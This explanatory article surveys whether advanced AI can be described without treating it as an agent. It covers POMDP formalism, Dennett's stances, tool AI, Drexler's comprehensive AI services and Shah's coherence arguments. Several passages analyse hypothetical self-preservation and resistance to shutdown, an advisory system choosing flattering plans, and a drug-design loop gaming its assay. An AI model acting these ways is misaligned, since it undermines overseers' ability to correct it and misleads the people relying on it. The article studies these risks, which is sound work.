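# Can advanced AI systems be described without treating them as agents?

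## The agent model and what a rival description must explain

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, usually in pursuit of a goal. The term covers chess programs, warehouse robots and the language-model assistants that now browse the web and write software for their users. The idea shapes most discussion of what advanced AI might do to the world, because people who worry about a powerful system tend to ask what it wants and what it would do to get it. Since about 2012, some researchers have looked for descriptions that don't attribute wants to an AI system, treating it, for example, as a tool, a bare rule or one part of a larger process. Judging these attempts requires knowing what the agent model offers, and which parts of it are facts about a system and which come from the chosen way of describing it.

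The standard textbook definition of an agent, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers "anything that can be viewed as" sensing its surroundings and using actuators, such as motors, to act on them, according to the course notes *Agents*. The wording "can be viewed as" makes the definition permissive.

### The parts of the model

A robot vacuum illustrates the agent model. A boundary separates the agent from its environment. Observations come in across the boundary (a dirt sensor's reading, a bump against a chair leg) and actions go out (turn left, drive on, start the suction). A policy is the rule that maps what the vacuum has observed to what it does next. The goal, here a clean floor, is the standard for comparing policies.

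*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By that rule, the vacuum's wheels, brushes and sensors belong to the environment. So does the computation that scores its performance, even if that computation runs on a chip inside the vacuum. The boundary between agent and environment can also change with the purpose of the analysis. A driver's actions might be muscle twitches, turns of the steering wheel or choices of where to go.

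The usual mathematical form of all this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research to an AI readership. It has six ingredients:

- S, the possible states of the world (where the vacuum is, which patches are dirty);
- A, the available actions;
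- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, which allows for wheels that slip on a rug;
- R(s, a), the reward to expect from action a in state s;
- Ω, the possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o once action a has led to s′.

The vacuum never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

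b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The policy then maps belief states to actions. The best policy has the highest expected sum of future rewards, where each reward is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

An example in the same paper has four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. A robot starts in one of the other three, each equally likely, and tries to move east. This succeeds nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot moves west. If it then does not see the goal, the probabilities it assigns to the four squares, from west to east, are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt to move east, still without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is probably at the east end, past the goal, so a good policy sends it back west. A robot vacuum looking for its charging dock could do the same calculation.

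Most of the model's power comes from the reward, as does much of the argument about it. Sutton and Barto hypothesize that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. The formalism also usually assumes that the rules of the problem stay fixed while the system runs, so that one unchanging policy can be the best. Critics of the agent model have since attacked this assumption.

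People now apply the old agent model to systems built on language models. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes that computer scientists treat agency as a basic concept on a par with the process, the operating system's unit of running software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A language model alone maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing afterwards. When it runs in a loop with memory, tools and a goal stated in plain English, it can produce a course of action that no programmer wrote down in advance. Foster grants that the model inside the loop is still a fixed function. Whether one sees a fixed function or something pursuing a goal therefore depends partly on whether one draws the boundary around the model or the whole loop.

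### What people mean when they call a system an agent

Someone who calls the vacuum an agent may mean that it can be described as one, that this is the best description of it, or that it contains something that works as a goal and a plan. People easily confuse these three claims, which require very different evidence.

Nearly any system can be described as an agent, so describing one that way tells us little. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of rolling down its hill. Inferring rewards from behaviour has the same problem, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior choices, including where to draw its boundary, which causal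 variables to consider and what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal.

That argument is philosophical, but the theorems in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) point to a similar conclusion. In the paper's framework, every system has at least a trivial description in terms of goals and beliefs, and every deterministic system can be assigned a goal and a set of beliefs that make its actual behaviour the only optimal one. The construction gives the system the contrived belief that any departure from its actual behaviour will permanently ruin its chances of achieving the goal.

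Claiming that the agent description is the best one requires a standard for comparing descriptions, which McGregor and colleagues say their framework lacks. Other writers have suggested some. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would allow talk of beliefs and wants only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, which excludes the thermostat. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets a threshold that only some recommender systems, the software that picks a user's next video or product, might meet. Those that keep a lasting record of the user and visibly steer toward an objective may qualify as agents, while many others count as statistical pattern matching. Neither standard is obviously right, and a borderline system could be classified either way.

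The claim about what is inside needs a different kind of evidence. Roli's slides, *Intelligent agents*, reproduce Russell and Norvig's simplest vacuum, which operates in a world of two squares, A and B. It has four rules: if A is dirty, suck; if A is clean, go right; if B is dirty, suck; if B is clean, go left. None of them represents a clean floor as a goal. A second vacuum might contain a map, a target condition and a search procedure, but in a two-square world nobody could tell the two apart by watching. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues more generally that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular and risks mistaking mimicry for agency.

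A machine's internal states provide useful but limited evidence about whether it has goals. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) examine whether those states can be interpreted as beliefs that update by Bayes' rule, and whether the machine's outputs are optimal given those beliefs. The machine's dynamics rule out many interpretations. But even in a successful interpretation, the hidden states and rewards need not exist in the machine or the world. A consistent interpretation is therefore some evidence about how a system works, but falls well short of showing that the system contains a goal. Researchers have tried to get stronger evidence with formal tests of agency.

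### Dennett's three stances

Much of this debate goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how a person might predict a chess computer's next move. Someone taking the physical stance would trace the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. Someone taking the design stance would learn the program, assume that every part does its job, and follow the instructions. Someone taking the intentional stance would credit the machine with certain information and goals, then work out its most rational move. Even in 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for their own designers to predict from the program, so an opponent had little choice but to take the intentional stance.

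Predictions from the design stance fail when a component burns out, and predictions from the intentional stance fail when the program is badly written, because that stance assumes the design is good. Dennett saw no contradiction in switching between stances. The computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, an engineer who wants to improve the machine takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer "really" has beliefs, since the predictions are the same either way.

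That last move left this view open to the charge that beliefs and goals are convenient fictions. Dennett (1991) replied in *Real Patterns* with an argument about compression. A picture made of 900 black or white dots can always be transmitted dot by dot, using 900 bits. If the picture shows black and white bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars ("ten black, ten white" and so on) and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real when some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Observers with different senses and interests notice different patterns, but none of them can make a random picture compressible.

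Dennett then turned to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule about how many of each cell's neighbours are on. Mathematicians have shown that these cells could form a working computer, which could be programmed to play chess. Someone who knows the rule could predict this enormous configuration perfectly by updating trillions of cells. Someone who guesses that it plays chess can predict its behaviour by working out White's best move, and will usually be right with a tiny fraction of the effort. Astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett observed that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them.

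This is a good answer to the charge of mere convenience, but it does not support the claim that a system has internal goals and plans, and Dennett did not think it did. One of his pictures began as a blurry scatter of dots. A simple routine then picked small windows at random and changed every dot in each window to the window's majority colour. Fairly crisp bars appeared, though no step of the routine specified bars. The kind of order that people describe in terms of beliefs and goals might arise in the same way, from many small causes.

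Dennett also conceded that two interpreters could use different patterns to predict the same woman's behavior and do equally well over the long run, yet disagree even about whether she will kill herself. In his view, no deeper fact would determine which of them had described her real beliefs. So the agent description of an AI system can be real even if other descriptions of it are real too.

### Rival descriptions and how to test them

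There are two broad kinds of alternative to the agent model. A policy-level description states the policy and its effects without attributing a goal. One example is the four-line table, together with the fact that, if no new dirt falls, both squares are clean within three steps from any starting point. A process-level description covers something larger, such as training, a market or an institution, where no single participant need intend the result. In natural selection, for example, variants that respond well to their surroundings leave more offspring, and after enough generations the whole population responds well, though no creature aimed at that. Dennett used selection to justify ascribing beliefs and desires to the individual creatures, but a process-level description does not take that step. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise treats the interaction of humans, AI agents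 and their environment as its unit of analysis.

Three tests can compare any rival description with the agent model. The test on goals is whether the description predicts behaviour in new circumstances. Behaviour is goal-directed when it keeps reaching the same outcome as circumstances change, so we can check for it by changing them. Suppose someone swaps the vacuum's motor wires, so that "right" drives it left. The four-line vacuum, sitting in a clean square A, will push against the wall until its battery dies. A vacuum that keeps track of where its movements take it could work out the fault and reach B. If we described both as seeking a clean floor, we would predict the first one's behaviour wrongly, while its four-line table predicts it correctly. The goal description works better for the vacuum with the map, because a table would need new lines for every flat and every fault.

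A description accounts for a system's influence if it specifies what difference the system makes compared with a stated baseline, such as its absence. A POMDP can in principle do this by comparing the floor under the vacuum's policy with the floor under a policy of doing nothing. The comparison is only as accurate as the transition probabilities T, which are easy enough to estimate for a floor, but nobody has them for an economy. Knowing the system's goal does not make up for missing probabilities, because a weak system with ambitious goals changes very little.

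Control is people's ability to change what a system brings about through an intervention whose effect they can predict. A description meets this test if it identifies which intervention would change the result. The agent model identifies the reward. Sutton and Barto warn that rewards are easy to misuse, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. The table identifies a line that someone could edit. Dennett gives an example from outside computing, a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" and draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what passers-by can understand from the sign matters more than changing its colour or lettering, so anyone who wants a smaller crowd should start with the words. The best description for control may not be the best for prediction, much as the repairman and the opponent need different stances toward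 the same machine.

The agent model also predicts instrumental convergence, which underlies much of the worry about AI agents. Agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping their goals from being altered, because these help with almost any goal. If this holds for capable AI systems, one with a harmless-sounding task might resist shutdown or compete with people for resources, even though nobody designed it to do either.

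*Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a can-collecting robot that seems to show self-preservation in miniature. It earns one point per can and loses three whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Recharging earns nothing, yet for many settings of the numbers the best policy is to recharge when the battery is low. This depends entirely on the penalty. A rescue also refills the battery, so without the penalty, searching on a low battery always beats going home to recharge. Now suppose that a flat battery ends the robot's working life, still with no penalty. A robot that gives enough weight to future cans will then stop searching when its charge is low, and will recharge or wait, because it can then collect more cans later. Self-preservation appears in this version because the loss is permanent and the robot's policy takes account of a long future. A description that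 drops goals needs another way to predict when such behaviour will appear, or a reason to think that it will not.

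## Tools and services in place of agents, from 2012 onward

One of the first serious proposals for doing without agents came from outside the field. Holden Karnofsky co-directed GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The institute expected a future AI to have a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to outcomes, and to reshape the world to maximize that score. It therefore hoped to find a utility function acceptable to humans before anyone built the machine. In a long critique, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster under this plan above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

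### Tool AI and the reply to it

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. As Karnofsky described them, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely intermediate effects and the other options that scored well. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the first step from the second, which Karnofsky believed was possible in nearly all modern software.

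He conceded that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps, but his claim was about what determines the program's behavior. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but nothing in its instructions would lead it to deceive the user. This distinguished it from the "oracle" of earlier writing, a question-answering AI that people mostly pictured as a confined agent.

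Karnofsky also anticipated some objections. One was that collecting data is itself an action, and he replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and only recommend collecting more. Another was that a program that improves itself might turn into an agent, but he thought programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and take out a better tool. He granted that people racing for power might build agents regardless, but he expected them to ignore safety theory too, so he considered this a security problem.

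Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied later that year. He mainly objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that somebody has to turn into a program. No general planner can examine every possible plan, so its recommendations will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for. Displaying the result is even harder. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue favoured a pawn move would have been a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may have to trust that it works.

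One could require the plan to be understandable, but then the program has to search for outputs that produce a certain state of mind in the reader, and that search can go wrong too. A comment preserved in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the critique, makes the point with a joke. Someone asks a tool for peace on earth, it displays the message "press Enter for achieving peace", and two years later there are only crickets.

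Yudkowsky also doubted that most software is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A computer reallocates its memory and a car applies stability control without first getting the user's approval, but people notice the small part of software that interacts with them. He seems to have been right about this. On safety, the two men were partly discussing different cases. Karnofsky's scheme works well for a route, which a driver can judge by looking at the map, but much less well for a plan that nobody can evaluate.

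### Which step of the loop to remove

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), locates the disagreement more exactly. It breaks the standard agent into five steps:

1. observe the world;
2. build a model from the observations;
3. forecast the effects of possible policies;
4. choose the policy whose consequences have the highest expected utility;
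5. carry it out.

An advanced nonagent is a powerful program that performs some but not all of these steps. Removing only the fifth step, by limiting the system to a text channel, achieves little, because the text becomes the system's action and its readers become part of the environment it optimizes.

The important change comes at step four. An ordinary agent that produces plans picks the plan π with the highest E[U | do(π)], the expected utility of issuing that plan, including the effects of people's reactions. A planning oracle picks the plan with the highest E[U | do(π), people carry out π]. Suppose that plan A would save 100 lives but has only a 30% chance of being accepted, while plan B would save 60 and has a 90% chance because its prose is flattering. If a rejected plan saves nobody, the agent scores A at 30 and B at 54, and recommends B. The oracle scores them at 100 and 60 and recommends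 A, because it assumes that people carry out the plan, so flattery doesn't raise B's score.

Whether a system is a tool depends more on how it selects its outputs than on whether it can act directly in the world. If a developer trains an advisory system on how often users accept its advice, the system will come close to choosing advice for its effect on users, as an agent would, even if it is called a tool.

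Arbital describes several other ways in which such a design might fail. A program that only estimates probabilities, much like the one in the later Scientist AI proposal, might be unable to direct its own thinking well enough to compete. A program that imitates people might have to imitate their planning. Heavy training on rewards might produce a system that plans internally, where its designers can't see it. The entry presents all of these as hypothetical. *Tools want to become agents* adds a simpler possibility. If a user asks for the best plan their resources allow, that plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is one of those resources.

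Arbital concludes that the five-step agent reflects real divisions in how such systems work, and that proposals to remove a step often feel like "carving against the joints". This is a fair warning that the steps may be hard to separate, but it doesn't show that separating them is impossible. The planning oracle is at least one example of a clean separation in theory.

### Why people turn tools into agents

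Even a workable tool AI might become an agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which the writer Gwern Branwen published in 2016 and later extended, argues that acting makes a system both more valuable and more intelligent.

The economic argument starts with the person who checks the tool's output. If that person at first takes up half the time a decision needs, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining time, so further improvements to the machine help less. In general, if people initially account for a fraction h of the time, improving the machine can speed up the process by at most a factor of 1/h, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

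Over time, a person working with a program may add mistakes as well as delay. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans picked among moves that the program suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided who won. Besides, people use Google Maps to get somewhere, and the directions are only a means to that.

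The argument about intelligence is less familiar. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern finds places for useful choices at every level of a learning system:

- During a computation, a network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep working.
- During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to learn from next and how large a correction to make.
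- When gathering data, it can ask for the labels that would teach it most.
- At the design stage, it can search for better network structures.
- In the outside world, it can run experiments.

A program can gain a lot by choosing its own data. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where "no" turns into "yes", to within an error of ε. If it learns from randomly chosen labelled points, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels. If it picks each point itself, halving the uncertain stretch every time, it needs about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that means about ten labels instead of roughly a thousand. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, first learned by predicting human moves. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that were not in the human games.

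"Action" has a broad meaning in this argument, though. A network that shifts its attention to another word in a sentence acts only in a weak sense. A classifier that chooses the next photograph to label still has a limited job, and it gains nothing from money or extra servers unless its developers score it on something far beyond that job. Gwern has shown that making choices helps at every level of a learning system, but it doesn't follow that having open-ended goals helps. Experiments in the outside world are the hard case, because they change that world.

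The economic argument has held up better. Companies now sell many AI agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same reason as Gwern, which is that users want them. Gwern's essay also shows that a tool can have great influence without executing anything. So many drivers follow Google Maps and similar apps that the apps change traffic patterns, and by finding the best route for each driver separately, they can make an area's traffic worse for everyone. This effect can be measured by comparison with a city without the apps, without attributing a goal to the software.

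### Comprehensive AI Services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, offered a more ambitious alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described AI in terms of services rather than systems, where a service is a task performed for a client, either a person or another program. His approach allows AI systems to act without people approving every step. Even a self-driving car can be described as a set of services, in which perception, planning and guidance software supply one another.

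A typical service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translator might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and nothing that happens afterwards affects its score. Staying switched on and gathering resources are useful to a system with a goal that extends into the future, such as the can-collecting robot, but the translator has no such goal. On this account, instrumental convergence comes from goals of indefinite scope, and a system can be extremely intelligent without having one.

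Drexler also disputed the idea that optimizing a system harder makes it more dangerous. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers optimized it for speed alone. Likewise, if an AI system's objective is bounded and penalizes computation and side effects, stronger optimization should remove abilities that the task doesn't need. Drexler thought that services would naturally meet both conditions, but one of his own examples, the chatbot XiaoIce, shows that they don't do so automatically. Its makers trained it partly to keep conversations going as long as possible.

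The "comprehensive" part depends on treating AI development as a set of services too. Learning to program changes a person, but a computer system can build a second system that has the new ability without changing itself. Drexler therefore identified general intelligence with the capacity to develop new capabilities on demand, and located that capacity in a pool of cooperating services. Some interpret what a client wants and suggest designs, while others build and test the product, monitor its use, and feed the results into the next version. Self-driving cars already work this way. The fleet gathers millions of miles of experience, and a central developer uses it to train a new version and sends that to the cars, so no individual car has to learn on the road.

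By the same reasoning, if AI can eventually automate any human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can automate AI research. Progress could then become very fast, because improvements would lead to further improvements across a whole industry, without any single machine needing to rewrite itself. The process would not need an agent to drive it, though the development services could build one, such as a robot butler, for a client who ordered it. Because the services could supply whatever a self-modifying general agent might offer, Drexler saw little reason to build such an agent.

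He presented the model both as a description of how the industry already worked and as advice to keep working that way. This makes the model hard to test, because a company that builds a single all-purpose agent would count against the description, but the advice may still be good. He did not claim that a world of services would be safe. The risks he listed include misuse by criminals and other bad actors, addictive applications, and faster routes to dangerous agents.

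### Would the services stay separate?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Drexler's scenario more likely than any other single scenario, but he saw that it could fail if researchers discovered one learning algorithm that works for everything. General agents could then arrive before the services had spread, and someone would build them because the economic gains would still be available. A single system may also do better work than several separate ones, because every handover between systems takes time and loses context.

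Drexler argued in 2019 that any technique that could produce a general agent could more easily produce services, and that developers get broad competence most reliably by combining focused parts. A general learner also may not have to be an agent, since developers could put the same powerful algorithm inside every service and give each copy a narrow job.

Drexler had expected specialized systems, but a single large language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023 he acknowledged that this had substantially weakened his claim that all-purpose agents would be more complicated to build. He also acknowledged that somebody was likely to build them. He still thought that describing AI as services fitted how people used the models, since companies adapt a general model to a particular role through further training and instructions. A language model may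 have no goals of its own and still play a character who has them, so an argument that intelligence doesn't require ambition is only partly reassuring. Drexler now expected the gravest danger to come from irresponsible or malicious people.

The other major objection is that a network of services might itself amount to a single agent. It often rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. Drexler pointed out that even a system that never acts, acts only once, or values all outcomes equally satisfies these conditions. Even if every service meets them, it doesn't follow that the network does, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different parties. Services can compete for a job or criticize one another's proposals, and those that are fixed functions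 cannot bargain with each other or adapt to one another's purposes. A client can also consult one service and then its rival, which would make no sense if they were a single entity.

These points show that a network need not be an agent, but they don't rule out that a particular network is one. Customers can also talk to two rival salespeople at the same company, yet it is still often useful to predict the company's behaviour from its interest in profit. Drexler conceded that people could assemble services into a unitary agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. One way to find out whether it has emerged in a given network is to disturb the network and watch what happens.

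### Drexler's later versions

In November 2025 Drexler published an essay called "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything". He has since admitted that the title leaves out important qualifications. The essay argues that animals and AI models are selected for different things. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so self-preservation came to underlie everything else they did. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, and the training objective does not include a model's own survival. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's overview of two years of essays, grants that such models can represent goals and behave in goal-directed ways. It treats these as learned patterns that a context can activate, and denies that they organize the whole system the way hunger and fear organize an animal.

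The contrast with evolution is real, but it isn't enough on its own to support the conclusion, since the can-collecting robot came to protect its battery without any reward for survival. The translator's short horizon keeps it from developing similar behavior, but developers can lengthen horizons whenever customers will pay for longer projects. Drexler seems to accept this. He agrees that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but argues that high capability doesn't require building them.

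Drexler therefore models large projects on institutions. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and people choose among them with advice from other systems that look for faults. Specialized systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan, each with a defined budget and limited authority, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Humans reached the Moon in roughly this way, without anyone understanding the whole project. Drexler expects the opposed roles to make collusion difficult, so that the results are trustworthy even if some components are not.

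In a related account, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt divides agency into four separable parts. Someone making tea has a goal (a cup of tea), awareness of the situation (where the kettle is), an ability to plan (go downstairs and put it on) and a capacity to act (hands and legs). Different parties can supply these. A coach provides planning but takes the goal and most of the facts from the client. A web designer takes the goal from an employer and works out the details alone. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal. Ordinary code and standard formats (the scaffold) can connect AI components in the same ways. It remains unclear whether developers can train a very strong planner without accidentally giving it ulterior motives.

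Cotton-Barratt's *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* warmly recommends Drexler's work but also lists questions it leaves open. The first and most damaging is when people will want agents even if powerful systems without agency are plentiful. Drexler also says little about the trend toward very large models that only a few companies can afford, which of AI's effects will come first, or how his hypercapable world might go badly wrong. He doesn't spell out which technical or policy work would be especially valuable. Cotton-Barratt reads him as describing what people could build, not predicting or prescribing what they will build. That reading makes the gaps easier to forgive, but it still leaves open how strongly people will be drawn to agents.

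### A drug as a chain of services

Gwern describes the simplest tool version of drug design, in which a program learns from known chemicals which new ones might be useful drugs, and doctors run the trials. A fuller chain of steps, with invented numbers, might look like this.

| Service | Its task | Who could stop the work there |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | State the target protein, the acceptable toxicity and the budget | The company's managers |
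| Generator | Propose 10,000 molecules | The team running the model |
| Predictor | Estimate how well each molecule binds to the target and how toxic it is | The same team |
| Critic | Look for reasons why the best candidates would fail | Whoever reads its reports |
| Laboratory | Make and test 50 molecules | The laboratory manager |
| Development | Retrain the predictor on the results and release a new version | Whoever approves releases |
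| Trial | Test one candidate in patients | Doctors and regulators |

The goal of curing a disease is in the brief and in the minds of the people who wrote it, not in the generator or the predictor, whose jobs end once they have produced molecules and numbers. But suppose the company lets the middle five services run in a loop. If one chemical supplier closes, failed orders will come back as poor results, the retrained predictor will give lower scores to molecules that need that supplier, and the loop will find others that bind just as well. The loop is therefore goal-directed by the test of changed circumstances, even though no single part of it is.

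The loop's goal also differs slightly from the company's, because it selects molecules that score well in the laboratory test. If the test detects binding by a glow, the loop may settle on molecules that glow by themselves. An engineer who thinks of the loop as "trying to cure the disease" will miss this, but one who knows how each service selects its output has a good chance of catching it.

Several people could stop the chain, which is an advantage over a single opaque system. Whether the company keeps them depends partly on how much time they add to each round, following Gwern's arithmetic. If a round takes an hour of computation, a day of human review and a week in the laboratory, removing the reviewers would make it only about 14% faster, so the company has little reason to do so. If automation cuts the laboratory work to a day, removing them nearly doubles the speed. The pressure to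 drop human review can therefore grow because another step became faster, even if the AI under review hasn't changed.

Stopping the services would not remove the goal either, because the company would still want a drug to sell and could hire other suppliers. Drexler observed that organizations using AI services would naturally pursue resources and influence that the services themselves have no use for. No service in the chain gains anything by preventing a shutdown, as long as its scoring stops when its task is finished. If the company instead scored the development service on how many drugs reach the market over the next ten years, that service would gain by preventing a shutdown, since a shutdown would reduce the number.

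## Policies without goals, and what behaviour reveals (2018 to 2020)

Rohin Shah, who questioned whether Drexler's services would stay separate, also questioned why anyone expects an intelligent machine to have goals. In December 2018 he argued that the theorem many people took as proof does not settle the matter, because even a machine with no goal behaves as the theorem requires.

### Why coherence does not require a goal

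The argument he attacked starts with a person who will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. A trader who makes all three swaps gains three pennies and leaves the person with the same cup of tea. People whose choices are coherent, meaning that they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, can't be exploited this way, and their choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. A machine far more intelligent than we are would presumably correct any mistake we could spot, so it would look to us like a maximizer of expected utility. The argument's conclusion is that such machines will gather resources and resist shutdown.

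Shah accepted that the machine would look like a maximizer but rejected the conclusion. Take any policy π that makes no random choices, and let h be a complete history of what a system observes and does. Now define a utility function:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π takes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π is certain to get the maximum utility of 1, so π is optimal whatever actions it prescribes. This construction uses a contrived utility function. McGregor and colleagues later reached a similar result by giving a system contrived beliefs instead.

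The all-or-nothing scoring matters because, if U gave a point for each matching action, a policy of switching off after an hour could lose to one that broke the pattern once, stayed on and collected points all day. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), published a month before Shah's argument, used a similar construction for a more hopeful purpose. It

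 described rewarding an agent every few steps if and only if its history belonged to a set of acceptable histories. This showed that a suitable reward exists in principle, provided that acceptable behaviour is possible at all.

One of Shah's examples was a robot that just twitches, which could be a set of motors wired to a random number generator. If it breaks down on Tuesday, the matching utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it breaks down on Tuesday. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply and prevent breakdowns. Both robots maximize expected utility, but only the one that wants to twitch is worrying. The argument for instrumental convergence therefore needs a premise about goals that does not follow from coherence.

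The construction fails if utility can depend only on the state of the world, and not on the actions that led to it. For example, no utility function of this kind makes it better for a robot vacuum to circle a room forever than to stop. If one spot on the circle has the highest utility, the vacuum should stop there, and if all the spots are equally good, stopping is as good as circling. But as Shah pointed out, we still need a reason to think that an AI system will care about states of the world.

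One reason to expect goal-directed systems is that developers usually train systems by scoring results, which weeds out behaviour that goes round in circles. Another is that customers want results. Shah agreed that people would probably build goal-directed systems, but he wanted that prediction to rest on evidence about training and economics, not on a theorem. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence and goal-directedness are more closely connected than Shah allowed, though the force in her title is weaker than a proof. Such a force could plausibly act on a system with conflicting preferences, but it is less clear what it would do to the twitching robot, which has none.

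Shah's companion essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, applies the test of changed circumstances to two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically, one by searching for the best move and the other by looking it up in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly but the table program loses to almost anyone, so only the first seems to be trying to win. Shah suspected that people also use goals as a default explanation for anything impressive that they don't understand, much as they once explained wind and rain by gods.

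### Weighing agents against devices

Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah a year later, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, that only simple goals should count. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the one that scores best under Shah's utility function, but it would be much longer and no more accurate. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts it treats it as a maximizer, and that it seems goal-directed to a particular person when treating it as a maximizer is that person's best way of predicting it.

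Shah answered that some of his relatives predict their laptops' behaviour best by assuming the laptops have goals, but that this gives them no reason to fear the laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version that depends on the observer, but it doesn't apply to the version about the shortest program. That version is hard to use in practice because no general method can find the shortest program. A commenter on Fernandez's post added that anyone who understood a system's behaviour well enough to compare it with a maximizer's could probably say directly whether the system would deceive people.

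A mathematical version of the simplicity reply was already available. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two families of hypotheses about a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record. A device hypothesis states directly how the system responds to what has happened so far. An agent hypothesis states a utility function and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for it, with some chance of error. The observer starts out undecided between the families and applies Bayes' rule:

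P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the agent hypotheses, each with its own weight, and M_device is the same average over the device hypotheses. In the most general version, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write down has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

This deals with Shah's construction. His utility function contains the whole policy, so if the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the "goal" takes about 1,000 bits too, and calling the system an agent doesn't shorten the description. It does for the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, which plays Go at a high level even without any search. Describing that part as a device means listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when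 it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

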